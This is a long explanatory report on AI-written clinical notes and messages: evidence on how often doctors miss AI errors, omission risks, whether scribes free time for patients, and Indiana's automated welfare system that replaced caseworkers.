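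Neither the I-PASS trial nor these studies of AI-written reports tested replacing the spoken handoff with an AI summary. The review *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* found less evidence about patient outcomes for AI summaries than for ambient scribes. To test the replacement, researchers could give every ward the same kind of AI summary, randomly assign some wards to keep the spoken handoff, and look for errors as actively as Starmer's team did. Counting reported miscommunications wouldn't be enough, because staff who no longer talk at handoffs have fewer chances to discover that they have misunderstood each other.

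## Who catches the errors in notes and messages written by AI?

Hospitals rely on doctors to check AI-written notes and messages for errors before signing or sending them. Doctors catch many errors, but in the most direct test so far they missed about two-thirds of the faulty messages. After a note is signed or a message is sent, only patients and later clinicians can notice an error, and they often don't know enough to do so.

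### Where someone could notice an error

An ambient scribe drafts its note from a conversation in which doctor and patient can correct each other. Some patients now hear more of what the doctor finds. A doctor in Pennsylvania told KFF Health News that she has to say her physical exam findings aloud so that the scribe can record them. If she says "left knee" while holding the right one, the patient can correct her. But neither of them can correct the scribe's own mistakes at this stage, because they haven't seen the draft.

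The draft may be ready before the patient leaves. The review *For the record* cites a comparison in which scribes needed about a minute to write up a 15-minute consultation. Andrews (2026), in *Doctors increasingly see AI scribes in a positive light, but hiccups persist*, describes a doctor who showed her patient the AI's summary at the end of a visit. The end of the visit is probably the best time to find an error, because both people remember the conversation and can ask each other about it.

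Doctors often read the AI's draft hours after the visit. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reports that doctors in a pilot at UC Davis Health in California assessed their drafts a median of 3.9 hours afterward. By then the patient has gone home and the doctor may have seen several other patients.

After the doctor signs the note, the patient may read it on the portal, and other clinicians may read it for years. A clinician who wasn't at the visit can notice an error only if it contradicts something else in the record or what the patient tells them.

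Only the clinician can catch an error in an AI-drafted reply before it goes to the patient. Afterwards, the patient can tell if the reply is about the wrong knee, but she may not be able to tell if it wrongly blames her chest pain on heartburn, since she wrote because she didn't know what was causing the pain.

### What doctors miss in draft replies

In 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch errors in these drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the study. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area each handled 18 patient messages. Every message came with an AI draft that the physician could edit before "sending" it, and four of the drafts contained errors.

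Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelt the name of a drug, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave a parent information about stomach viruses when the child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a potentially fatal complication of diabetes.

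On average, the 20 physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts. At least 13 missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Only five noticed the problem with the reply about the child.

Between 35% and 45% of the 20 physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least four physicians must have edited each draft but left the error in. A hospital therefore can't assume that doctors who edit a draft have also checked it.

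The physicians liked the drafts. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted them and 75% said they were safe to use.

This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A doctor who reads a parent's message without a draft reply has to work out what might be wrong with the child and may think of diabetes, but a doctor who has a draft can just check whether it looks acceptable. A draft about a stomach bug does look acceptable, because stomach bugs are common and the advice would be right for most children who are vomiting.

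Biro's team thought the physicians might also have become less vigilant because 14 of the 18 drafts had no significant error. If so, a better model would make fewer errors, but doctors could become worse at catching the ones that remain.

The study has no comparison group of physicians who wrote their own replies, some of whom might also have missed the blood clot or given the same outdated advice about vaccines. The physicians in the study also knew that no real patient would read what they sent. In practice, a doctor might be more careful, or might remember that the child had been losing weight, but might also be rushed, with thirty other messages to answer.

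Clinicians often don't use the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 staff at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024 and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. A faulty draft does no harm if nobody uses it, but the study didn't measure errors. Staff preferred concise, informative drafts, so they may have rejected many for being long-winded rather than wrong.

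*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much editing such drafts would save by comparing AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. The study didn't observe anyone editing. It calculated that the best systems would reduce editing by only about a quarter, but one clinician's reply, treated as a draft for another clinician, also saved only 24%. Clinicians answer the same message in different ways, so the small saving doesn't mean that most of each AI draft was wrong.

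The AI drafts in the comparison also rarely asked questions. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medication in 30%, compared with 2% and 5% of drafts by models without special instructions or training. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) gives an example from the study, in which a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux wrote that she kept feeling sick. The AI suggested changes to her diet, while her doctor asked whether she could be pregnant.

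If the clinician sends a draft that only gives advice, the patient has less reason to reply with the detail that would show the advice is wrong. The gap may be smaller in practice, because these figures come from small models and many of the clinicians' replies came from a paid team with time to write ideal answers. Special training raised the models' rates to 29% for symptoms and 20% for medication, so this weakness looks fixable.

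### How often AI-written notes are wrong

In the UC Davis pilot, 31 doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. They checked 356 of the drafts for errors and rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it.

| Error in the draft | Notes affected | Notes where it posed a serious risk |
|---|---|---|
| Left out information | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Invented information | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
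| Wrongly included or misattributed something from the visit | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Could lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable group | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

About two-thirds of the drafts had no errors that the doctors noticed, but 19 (5.3%) had at least one that posed a serious risk. One told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which the doctor hadn't recommended. Another left out the patient's weight loss and fatigue. If the other drafts were similar, about 400 of the 7,545 would have contained an error this serious.

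The true rates are probably higher, because a doctor who had forgotten a patient's weight loss would have rated a note that omitted it as complete.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, avoided this problem by checking notes against transcripts. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. Some consultations were recordings with real clinicians and actors, and the researchers wrote others. AI models searched the notes for errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each one. The panel failed to refute at least one error in 31.3% of the notes. A doctor on the research team upheld 20 of 21 errors in one sample, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in another.

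No doctor had signed or corrected these notes, so the 31.3% is the share of drafts that contained an error. In a real clinic, doctors would have had a chance to fix the errors before the notes entered a patient's record.

Some of the errors would have been obvious to the doctor but not to anyone else. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. The doctor would know that no examination had taken place, but a specialist reading the note later would have little reason to doubt it. In another case, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. That could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

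The scribes had no access to patient records, so they sometimes invented names and dates that a clinic's own system might have supplied. Excluding those errors reduces the figure to 24.8%. The definition of an error affects the figure much more. In a sample of 115 notes, the strict panel found errors in 27.8%, but one of the models flagged 96.5% when the researchers told it to flag anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected.

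Unlike those two studies, a Veterans Health Administration study tested whether clinicians write better notes than AI scribes. It is described in UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing which were written by AI. The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases. For a visit about back pain, they scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes scored 20.3, according to The Hospitalist.

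Some of the recordings were hard to follow. NEJM Clinician reports that two included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the doctor and patient wore masks. It was fair to include these problems because they happen in real clinics. But the clinicians in the study wrote from recordings, whereas doctors usually write from memory while the next patient waits. The raters also judged qualities such as organisation and usefulness, so a note could get a low score without being wrong.

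Doctors' own notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers found invented information in 31% of AI-written notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. An AI scribe vendor ran the study on its own product, and the reviewers answered only one yes-or-no question per note about invented information. Still, the patients in Bell's survey found many mistakes before AI scribes were common.

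Scribes are also improving. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested one that used video as well as sound to record simulated medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 details (2%) wrong, and only 10 of those errors were omissions. In one potentially serious error, it recorded no known allergies for a patient who was allergic to prawns. Fox and colleagues cite the study as evidence that video prevents almost all the omissions that occur with sound alone. But Fox's own notes date from June and August 2026, so recent commercial scribes were still making many mistakes.

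### Why missing information is hardest to catch

Some errors are so strange that almost any reader would notice them. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Dutch-speaking cardiologists describe a scribe that turned pantoprazole, a drug for stomach acid, into "plantenzorg", which means plant care. They also found advice to continue chemotherapy in one of their drafts. Plausible errors are harder to spot. In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, a doctor at UConn Health says a scribe recorded her patient as vegetarian after the patient said she could try eating more meat for protein.

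In both cases the doctor could object to something on the page, which isn't possible when the error is an omission. Omissions were the most common error in both the UC Davis pilot and *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025), a separate study in which residents and researchers read scripts based on 11 real consultations aloud to two commercial AI scribes. The residents found 127 errors in the 44 drafts, and 88 of them were omissions.

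Biro points out that doctors can recognise a wrong statement when they read it but have to recall a missing one. If a draft lists methadone for a patient who has never taken it, the doctor has a good chance of noticing. If the patient mentioned getting breathless on the stairs and the scribe left it out, the doctor has to remember the remark, which is harder after seeing several more patients. A clinician who wasn't at the visit can't tell from the note that anything is missing, because it looks the same as one for a patient who breathes normally.

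Scribes also leave out what isn't spoken, such as the hesitation the UConn doctor mentioned. A doctor who writes her own note might record that a patient paused before answering a question about alcohol. If she starts from a draft that reads "drinks occasionally", she has to remember the pause and decide to add it.

Software has trouble with omissions too, even when it can compare the note with a transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to Fox's audit, tested AI models as checkers. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, they scored 0.79 to 0.94 at detecting added or altered information but only 0.50 to 0.63 at detecting missing information. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two methods of this kind caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged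 6.2% of the good ones.

Omissions are hard to count because researchers have to decide what belongs in a note. They made up 54% to 86% of the errors in three earlier audits but only 23% in Fox's. One reason is that Fox's panel often dismissed a suspected omission if the fact appeared anywhere in the note. A doctor might disagree if a penicillin allergy appeared in a paragraph about the patient's childhood but not under "Allergies". The results are closer for the share of notes with at least one omission, which was 15.4% in Fox's audit and 18% at UC Davis.

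### How much doctors correct

Regulators also rely on the doctor's review. In Great Britain, as Fox and colleagues explain, an AI scribe that summarises a consultation isn't regulated as a medical device if a clinician reviews the summary.

Good evidence suggests that many doctors take this review seriously. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 edits that 73 clinicians made to 200 notes in California. Many of the edits changed medical content, with 40% involving tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms and 27% medication. One clinician changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg. But the study can't show what share of errors clinicians catch, because the researchers chose only notes that someone had edited, and some of the changes reflected a clinician's preferences rather than an error.

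In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, most GPs said they had to review and adjust nearly every AI summary, and almost all said the scribe got the physical examination wrong. One GP kept making his own notes because he couldn't rely on the scribe. This gave him an independent record of the visit, but it also meant doing some of the work the scribe was supposed to save.

Some doctors change very little of what AI scribes write. In the UK survey *Ambient AI in primary care*, 41% of the GPs who used scribes said they corrected nearly all the documentation, while 16% corrected a tenth of it or less. At UC Davis, the average share of words that doctors changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. Of the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied figures, doctors left 14.9% unedited.

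An unedited note may have been correct, since doctors found no errors in about two-thirds of the drafts they assessed. But differences in the drafts alone can't easily explain the gap between 1.9% and 69.3%, which probably reflects doctors' habits. A doctor who rarely changes anything may also be reading less carefully.

Heavy editing doesn't prove that a doctor has caught the errors either. According to *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), clinicians mostly delete, condense and reorganise. A doctor could cut a rambling paragraph in half without noticing that the patient's chest pain is missing from it.

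In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), doctors reviewed notes from consultations that others, including an AI system, had conducted. They saw a clinically significant reason to edit in 40% of cases. Independent evaluators compared the notes before and after editing and found no significant improvement in the quality of care. The reviewing doctors hadn't heard the patients, so they could improve the wording or the plan but couldn't check the notes against their own memory of the conversation.

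Human review can work very well for some kinds of text. *For the record* cites a finding that it cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition software tries to write down every word, so its mistakes often produce nonsensical sentences, which reviewers can notice. Omissions from an AI scribe's summary are harder to notice because the summary usually still makes sense.

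### After the doctor signs

The parent in the Aquaphor case caught the scribe's error by reading the note, and KFF Health News advises patients to review their visit summaries carefully and report errors.

There doesn't seem to be any study of how often patients catch errors in AI-written notes. The evidence so far is individual stories. MDLinx's *‘Please, please proofread your AI notes’* (2026), for example, describes a physician assistant who found errors in an AI-written note about her own care. She had medical training, though, and Bell's survey suggests that patients with less education find fewer mistakes.

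If the patient doesn't notice an error, it can spread to other documents. Suppose an AI scribe leaves out a patient's breathlessness and her doctor signs the note. The doctor then refers her for a knee operation, and software drafts the referral letter from the note. Before the operation, an AI summary of her records mentions no breathing problems. The anaesthetist sees three documents that seem to agree, but the letter and the summary both depend on the first note. Perhaps only the patient remembers mentioning her breathlessness, and she may not bring it up again unless someone asks.

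In *AI Scribe Safety*, Sorin and Klang (2026) warn about this kind of spread. For example, someone may copy a wrong dose into the next medication list or follow a plan without knowing the reason for it. They give no data on how often this happens. As with text copied from earlier notes, correcting the original won't necessarily correct everything that people and software have based on it.

More documents also mean more readers, and some of them will talk to the patient. An anaesthetist who routinely asks whether patients can climb a flight of stairs would probably discover the breathlessness even if the summary left it out. Sorin and Klang want researchers to follow errors from the visit through to later notes, referrals and AI summaries, and to record whether anyone corrected them.

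### Do people catch more errors in human writing?

Researchers could test whether doctors catch fewer errors in AI text by putting the same errors into AI-written and human-written drafts and comparing how often doctors notice them. Nobody appears to have done this. The closest study, *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), compared answers that doctors wrote themselves with AI drafts that doctors had reviewed.

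Nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft from GPT-4o, and a third reviewed a draft and told the AI what to change. Colleagues then rated the answers without knowing which method had produced them.

| | Wrote from scratch | Edited the AI draft | Told the AI what to change |
|---|---|---|---|
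| Drafts changed | – | 34 of 144 | 51 of 144 |
| Answers rated harmful | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average length in characters | 90 | 335 | 352 |

The surgeons who edited AI drafts left about three-quarters of them unchanged, yet their answers were harmful half as often as answers written without drafts. Average ratings for accuracy, completeness and safety were also higher for the answers that began as AI drafts. Even before editing, the drafts seem to have been better than what surgeons typed in under a minute, so patients could have been safer even if the surgeons missed some of the AI's errors.

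The AI's drafts contained errors that a reviewer could miss. One draft told patients that no needle goes into the eye during the operation, and a surgeon corrected it. Another surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he let the AI tell them one week because the advice was "not completely wrong". This may be automation bias, or he may have accepted that other surgeons give different advice. One of his colleagues thought the hospital would prefer all its surgeons to give the same answer.

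The questions didn't come from patients the surgeons knew, so the study couldn't show whether knowing a patient helps a doctor catch errors. One surgeon suggested it would. He said his city patients swim in pools and his rural patients swim in wells, so he would answer a question about swimming differently depending on who asked.

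## Does AI give clinicians and patients more of each other's attention?

The eye surgeon who knew that his rural patients swim in wells presumably learned it by talking to them. Eric Topol, the cardiologist who looks forward to "keyboard liberation", thinks AI could give doctors more time for such conversations. *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2023), a doctoral thesis that disagrees with Topol, quotes his view that AI's greatest opportunity in medicine is to restore "the human touch" between patients and doctors, which he ranks above reducing errors and even curing cancer.

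He expects software to take over clerical work, which would leave doctors and patients more time to talk. He also expects it to improve every doctor's diagnostic skill and knowledge. Medical schools could then look for emotional intelligence in their applicants instead of brilliance.

If Topol is right, AI would strengthen informal channels. A doctor who isn't typing can see a patient frown at "two tablets a day", and a patient who doesn't feel rushed is more likely to mention her husband's blood thinners. In the invented clinic, AI drafts left 32 errors to be caught in conversation. If better conversations helped doctors and patients catch 70% of them, about 10 would get through, half as many as before the clinic adopted AI.

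### What the randomised trials found

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to one of two ambient scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to their usual way of writing notes. After two months, the Nabla group had cut its note-writing time by 9.5% compared with the control group. For the DAX Copilot group, the difference was 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so regular use might save more time.

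Scribe users also reported less burnout and a lighter workload, although some of the differences for Nabla users could have been due to chance. The physicians knew whether they had a scribe, and people who are pleased with a new tool may describe their whole job more favourably.

A trial in Wisconsin gave 66 clinicians an AI scribe in three waves of 22, in random order, according to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. Those still waiting for one were the comparison group. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time fell by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day. Clinicians were also less exhausted and scored lower on "interpersonal disengagement", a measure of how distant they feel from patients and colleagues. The company that made the scribe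 didn't fund the trial, according to Afshar and Baumann's *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The size of the time saving is still uncertain. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis of several studies, found a small average saving, but the result was compatible with anything from a large saving to a moderate increase in time. The evidence for less burnout is more consistent across the trials, but it relies on clinicians' self-reports.

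### Did patients get more attention?

Clinicians believe AI scribes help them pay attention. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* surveyed 263 clinicians at six US health systems before and after 30 days of using one. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports that the clinicians' ratings of their own focus on patients rose by about two points on a 10-point scale. The study had no comparison group, and a doctor who feels attentive may still miss a patient's worried look.

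In Singapore, Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026) measured attention more directly in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*. Observers in the room timed how long nine clinicians looked at their patients during 169 consultations. Each clinician ran one clinic session with the hospital's own scribe and another without it. Clinicians looked at the patient for 77.1% of the consultation with the scribe, compared with 69.6% without it.

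Consultations didn't get longer, so the increase was probably 25 to 50 seconds of eye contact per visit, which is long enough for a patient to correct a mistake such as the wrong knee. But clinicians chose which session to use the scribe in, and they and the observers knew when it was on. All nine clinicians were experienced users, so the results may be better than most clinics would get.

Patients noticed less change than clinicians did. Patel, Stout and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Listening Technology on the Patient Experience*, analysed surveys from 8,120 patients at Emory, an academic health system in Atlanta. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* used patient ratings from a network of emergency departments, and *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* used ratings from one medical group.

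| Who judged | Result with a scribe | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, about themselves | Focus on patients up 2.05 points on a 10-point scale | JUCM |
| Observers in the room | Eye contact up from 69.6% to 77.1% of the visit | Tan and colleagues |
| Emergency patients | 82.0% gave the top score for listening, against 76.6% without a scribe | *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* |
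| Emory outpatients | Slightly more satisfied with the time they got; no detectable difference in attention or communication | Patel and colleagues |
| Patients of one medical group | No change in satisfaction | *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* |

Even the small improvement at Emory may not be real. Patel and colleagues compared six ratings. If scribes affected none of them, there would still be roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one would look statistically significant. In the emergency departments, crowding or staffing could have affected the listening scores, and patients were no more likely to recommend the department.

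None of these patient surveys came from a randomised trial. UCLA Health's registry entry, *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (2026), describes a plan to fill this gap by comparing how patients in the UCLA trial rated their physicians on listening, respect, explanations and time spent, but it gives no results. In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ekstrom (2026) examined six prominent evaluations of scribes in real clinics and found that none used a validated measure of communication.

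Like the Pennsylvania doctor who says her exam findings aloud for the scribe, the 17 family physicians studied in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* spoke for the patient and the scribe at the same time. But patients can correct only what they understand. A patient can object to "your left knee is swollen" but probably not to "left-sided effusion", though the scribe can handle both.

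### Where the saved time went

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how AI scribes affect clinicians' time. It covers 8,581 clinicians at five US academic centres, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe, and compares changes in the adopters' time with changes in the other clinicians' time over the same months. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation and 13 fewer minutes on the electronic record as a whole. They also saw about one more patient every two weeks.

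A doctor with 24 hours of appointments a week would save about 40 minutes at the computer, and half of an additional 20-minute visit would take up 10 of them. Rotenstein and colleagues did not measure what clinicians did with the other 30 minutes. They may have had longer conversations with patients, but in Singapore consultations stayed the same length and the total time per patient hardly changed.

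Clinicians seem to have used little of the time saved to work less in the evening. In the 30-day survey, they said they spent 0.9 hours less per week catching up on notes after work. The computer logs in the five-centre study showed a drop of only three minutes per eight scheduled hours, which may have been due to chance. The drop was larger for some groups, including women and the few residents who had scribes. Clinicians mostly chose whether to adopt a scribe, so those who expected to benefit may be overrepresented.

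The savings are probably too small to explain why clinicians feel less burned out, a point that Rebecca Mishuris, one of the study's authors, makes in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. The reason may be that talking to a patient is less tiring when they aren't also composing a note. If so, scribes could improve conversations without making them longer, which would support part of Topol's argument.

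### Who decides what happens to the time?

Allison Pugh, a sociologist at Johns Hopkins University, predicts in AAMCNews' *Doctors, beware* (2025) that health systems will fill any time AI frees with more patients, because American medicine has never eased its demands on physicians. She studies what she calls "connective labor", the work of understanding another person so that the person feels seen. A patient who doesn't feel seen may not tell the doctor the truth, leaving the doctor without the information needed for a diagnosis.

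The five-centre study supports her prediction only weakly. The increase was small, at half a visit a week, and none of the centres required clinicians with scribes to book more patients. But the study's best estimates cover only the first five months, and an administrator who sees doctors finishing their notes earlier could add an appointment to every clinic the following year.

Pugh also worries about what scribes leave out. A doctor who treats diabetes told her that his scribe didn't start taking notes until about 20 minutes into a conversation. He had been asking whether the patient still lived with her sister and whether the sister took her shopping, which matters for someone who has to control what she eats. The doctor heard the answers, but a colleague who reads the note won't know that the sister has moved out. Pugh agrees that it is good when a scribe lets a doctor look at the patient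 more.

In *Prioritizing nurse–patient relationships in the digital transformation of nursing*, Topaz and Lipschuetz (2026) ask who owns the time that technology saves. Some studies they cite found that AI cut nurses' documentation time by a fifth to a half. A hospital could use that time to let nurses spend longer with patients or to assign each nurse more patients. Nurses caught most of the intercepted ordering errors in Boston, so this choice could greatly affect safety.

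They want hospitals to measure the time nurses spend with patients, cap workloads and write protected time into job descriptions and union contracts. In their paper, they argue for these policies but don't test them. If a hospital keeps appointments long, other people may have to wait for care, which delays the consultations where errors could be caught.

Hatherley argues that medical AI is more likely to damage trust, empathy, understanding and communication than to improve them. His argument covers machine learning across medicine, including systems that help doctors make diagnoses, where lack of time isn't the only concern. If software rates a patient's chest pain as low risk and she says it feels just like her father's heart attack, a doctor with plenty of time might still give her remark too little weight because the low rating has already reassured him.

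This philosophical argument dates from 2023, before most of the evidence on scribes. Results so far don't show the harm he predicts in scribe visits, where patients' ratings stayed level or rose slightly. But satisfied patients can still find it hard to contradict a doctor backed by software, and the surveys didn't measure that.

### Does a doctor who doesn't write the note remember less?

A doctor may look at the patient more but think less about the case afterwards. Writing a note forces her to put events in order and decide what they mean. As she types that a dry cough began in March, she might notice that she prescribed a blood pressure drug in February, and that this drug can cause a cough. If an AI scribe writes the same two facts in separate paragraphs, she has to make the connection while skimming the note.

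AHRQ warns that doctors may remember a visit less well if they didn't write the note, which also matters for later conversations. If a nurse phones to ask why a patient is on a drug, a doctor who has forgotten the reason can only read out the note.

None of the six evaluations of AI scribes that Ekstrom examined tested how having AI write the note affects clinical reasoning. The evidence she cites comes from other kinds of AI. In a study of prescribing software, wrong advice led clinicians to abandon a correct judgement in about 5% of cases. In another study, physicians who had been using AI performed worse when researchers took it away.

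Scribes could also improve doctors' memory of what patients say. A doctor who isn't typing may take in more, and this could outweigh the loss from not writing it down. Researchers could test this by asking doctors about their patients the next day, without their notes. Trainees would need a longer study because they are still learning to reason by writing notes. Ekstrom found no research that followed trainees over time.

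### AI "in the middle, not on top"

AI can also help patients prepare to talk to a clinician. *In the Middle, Not on Top* (Gong, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes CLEAR, a messaging system built for places where providers may see 40 to 80 patients a day, for five to seven minutes each. After a visit, a patient can use CLEAR to simplify the instructions and draft follow-up questions. The provider gets a summary of what the patient is unsure about and writes the answer.

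The researchers worked with 6 providers and 20 patients while designing the system, and with 8 providers and 20 patients in a later study. Patients said asking the AI felt safer than asking a clinician, especially when they feared a question was too basic or would take too long. They came to the next exchange with clearer questions. Providers said preparing replies took less effort.

This could make it easier for people to speak up, which they often don't dare to do through informal channels. A patient who is embarrassed to ask whether "twice daily" means two tablets at once may ask CLEAR, and her provider may then learn that she has been taking them together. But if the AI's explanation satisfies her, she may never send the question to her provider. She would then take her tablets correctly, but the provider wouldn't find out that she had been taking them wrongly for a week.

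Gong and colleagues also warn that people may treat the AI's summary as the definitive account even when it leaves out doubts and details. Their short workshop paper doesn't report how many participants held each view or compare CLEAR with ordinary messaging, so it shows that the idea appeals to some people but not that it helps them communicate better.

### Which uses are likely to help?

An AI scribe probably strengthens contact when the doctor uses the freed attention to watch and question the patient, and reviews the draft before the patient leaves. A system like CLEAR probably strengthens it when the patient's questions still reach a person who knows her. The case is weaker where the AI's answer ends the exchange, or where a hospital uses the saved time for extra appointments.

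None of these trials measured how many errors doctors and patients caught by talking. The UCLA physicians reported that they "occasionally" noticed clinically significant inaccuracies in the scribes' notes, but those were the software's mistakes, not the doctor's own, such as a misheard dose that the patient corrects. Researchers at Duke University plan to measure something closer to this. Their study's listing on MedPath, a trial registry site, says they will analyse how often patients ask questions and how doctors respond. Researchers could also compare recordings of visits with and without a scribe, counting how often a patient says "no, that's not right" and the doctor changes course.

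## What is lost when software replaces the human contact itself?

A doctor who uses an AI scribe still meets the patient, so either can say something sounds wrong. Other systems eliminate the meeting. Two governments did this with welfare benefits years before generative AI, using call centres, databases and fixed rules. Their software was much cruder than today's, but lawsuits and an official inquiry left an unusually full record of what went wrong.

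### Indiana's caseworkers

In December 2006, Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to modernise its welfare system. Under the plan described in the state supreme court's ruling in *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (David, 2019), people would apply online or through a call centre instead of meeting a caseworker, and a central operation would take over decisions from county offices. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks told NPR that online forms and regional call centres replaced about 1,500 local caseworkers.

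Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* describes a system organised around tasks instead of people. An applicant who called twice might have to explain her situation to two strangers, neither of whom was responsible for her case. According to Eubanks, the contract's key performance measures included the call centres' response time but not the accuracy of decisions.

Nobody counted the errors that caseworkers used to catch, but the failures suggest what some of them were. Eubanks's earlier essay, *caseworkers vs computers* (2013), describes an 80-year-old woman who lost her public health insurance because she missed a call to the eligibility line while in hospital with heart failure. A nun lost her benefits because her interview fell on a day when she was playing the church organ, though she had tried repeatedly to reschedule. Sheila Perdue, who is deaf, lost hers because she couldn't complete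 a telephone interview, which a caseworker who had met her would have known not to book. The software booked it automatically even though the agency knew about her disability, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Social-services recipients entitled to injunctive relief*.

The ACLU, the civil liberties group that sued the state, says applicants also had to send in as many as 20 to 30 documents, and that the agency rejected an application if any document was missing. Documents often disappeared or became unreadable when people faxed or scanned them. The rejection letter said the applicant had "failed to cooperate", without naming the missing document.

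Eubanks puts the number of denials in the first three years at more than 700,000 in the essay and at a million in the NPR interview. Many of those people may not have qualified, and applications more than doubled during the recession and the floods of 2008. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) provides a better measure, using records of nearly 3 million recipients. IBM's system reached only two-thirds of Indiana's counties, so the study could compare them with the rest. A year after automation, enrolment was down 15% for food stamps, 24% for cash assistance and 4% for Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

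Recipients had to prove every six or twelve months that they still qualified. Wu and Meyer found that the people who lost benefits tended to be needier, while those who failed to get onto a programme tended to be less needy. Much of the fall in Medicaid enrolment persisted after the state abandoned the system.

Problems appeared as soon as IBM introduced the system in a small pilot area. Louisville Public Media (2017) reports that the state cancelled the contract in late 2009 after complaints about long waits and lost documents. The state then switched to a "Plan B" that moved decisions back to local offices and brought back more face-to-face contact.

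Indiana and IBM sued each other. IBM blamed the recession and the floods, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Supreme Court Rules For State Over IBM*, and a trial judge initially ruled in its favour. In 2016 the state supreme court decided that IBM had seriously breached the contract, and IBM ended up owing $78.2 million. The judges didn't decide whether a well-run system could do without caseworkers.

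Applicants won a separate case, *Perdue v. Gargano* (Dickson, 2012), in which the same court ruled that the rejection letters violated their right to due process because they explained too little. It also ruled that the agency had to accommodate Perdue's disability, but not necessarily by giving her a caseworker. According to the ruling, the form that asked for documents gave the name and contact details of the applicant's interviewer, but the rejection letter gave only a toll-free number and a mailing address, so applicants lost their named contact when they had most reason to object.

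### Was it the missing caseworkers or the rules?

A caseworker could have prevented some of these errors, but so could better rules or more staff.

| What went wrong | What a caseworker could have done | What else could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The software booked a phone interview for a deaf woman | Arranged to meet her | A note on her file that blocked phone bookings |
| Documents disappeared after applicants sent them | Remembered seeing them, or asked for another copy | A receipt for each document |
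| One missing document led to rejection | Called the applicant before the deadline | A rule that allowed more time |
| Callers waited 30 to 50 minutes and then hung up | Answered a direct line, if the caseload allowed | More call-centre staff |
| Letters didn't say what was missing | Explained it | A specific letter |

Wu's *Welfare Cuts and Well-Being* lists other burdens that began when caseworkers left, including zero tolerance for errors and a requirement to resubmit every eligibility document. The fall in enrolment reflects the combined effect of all these changes, so we can't tell from it how much of the harm came from the loss of contact. *How America Uses Digital Tools to Punish Its Poor*, Pacific Standard's review of Eubanks's book, also questions whether technology was as central as she suggests.

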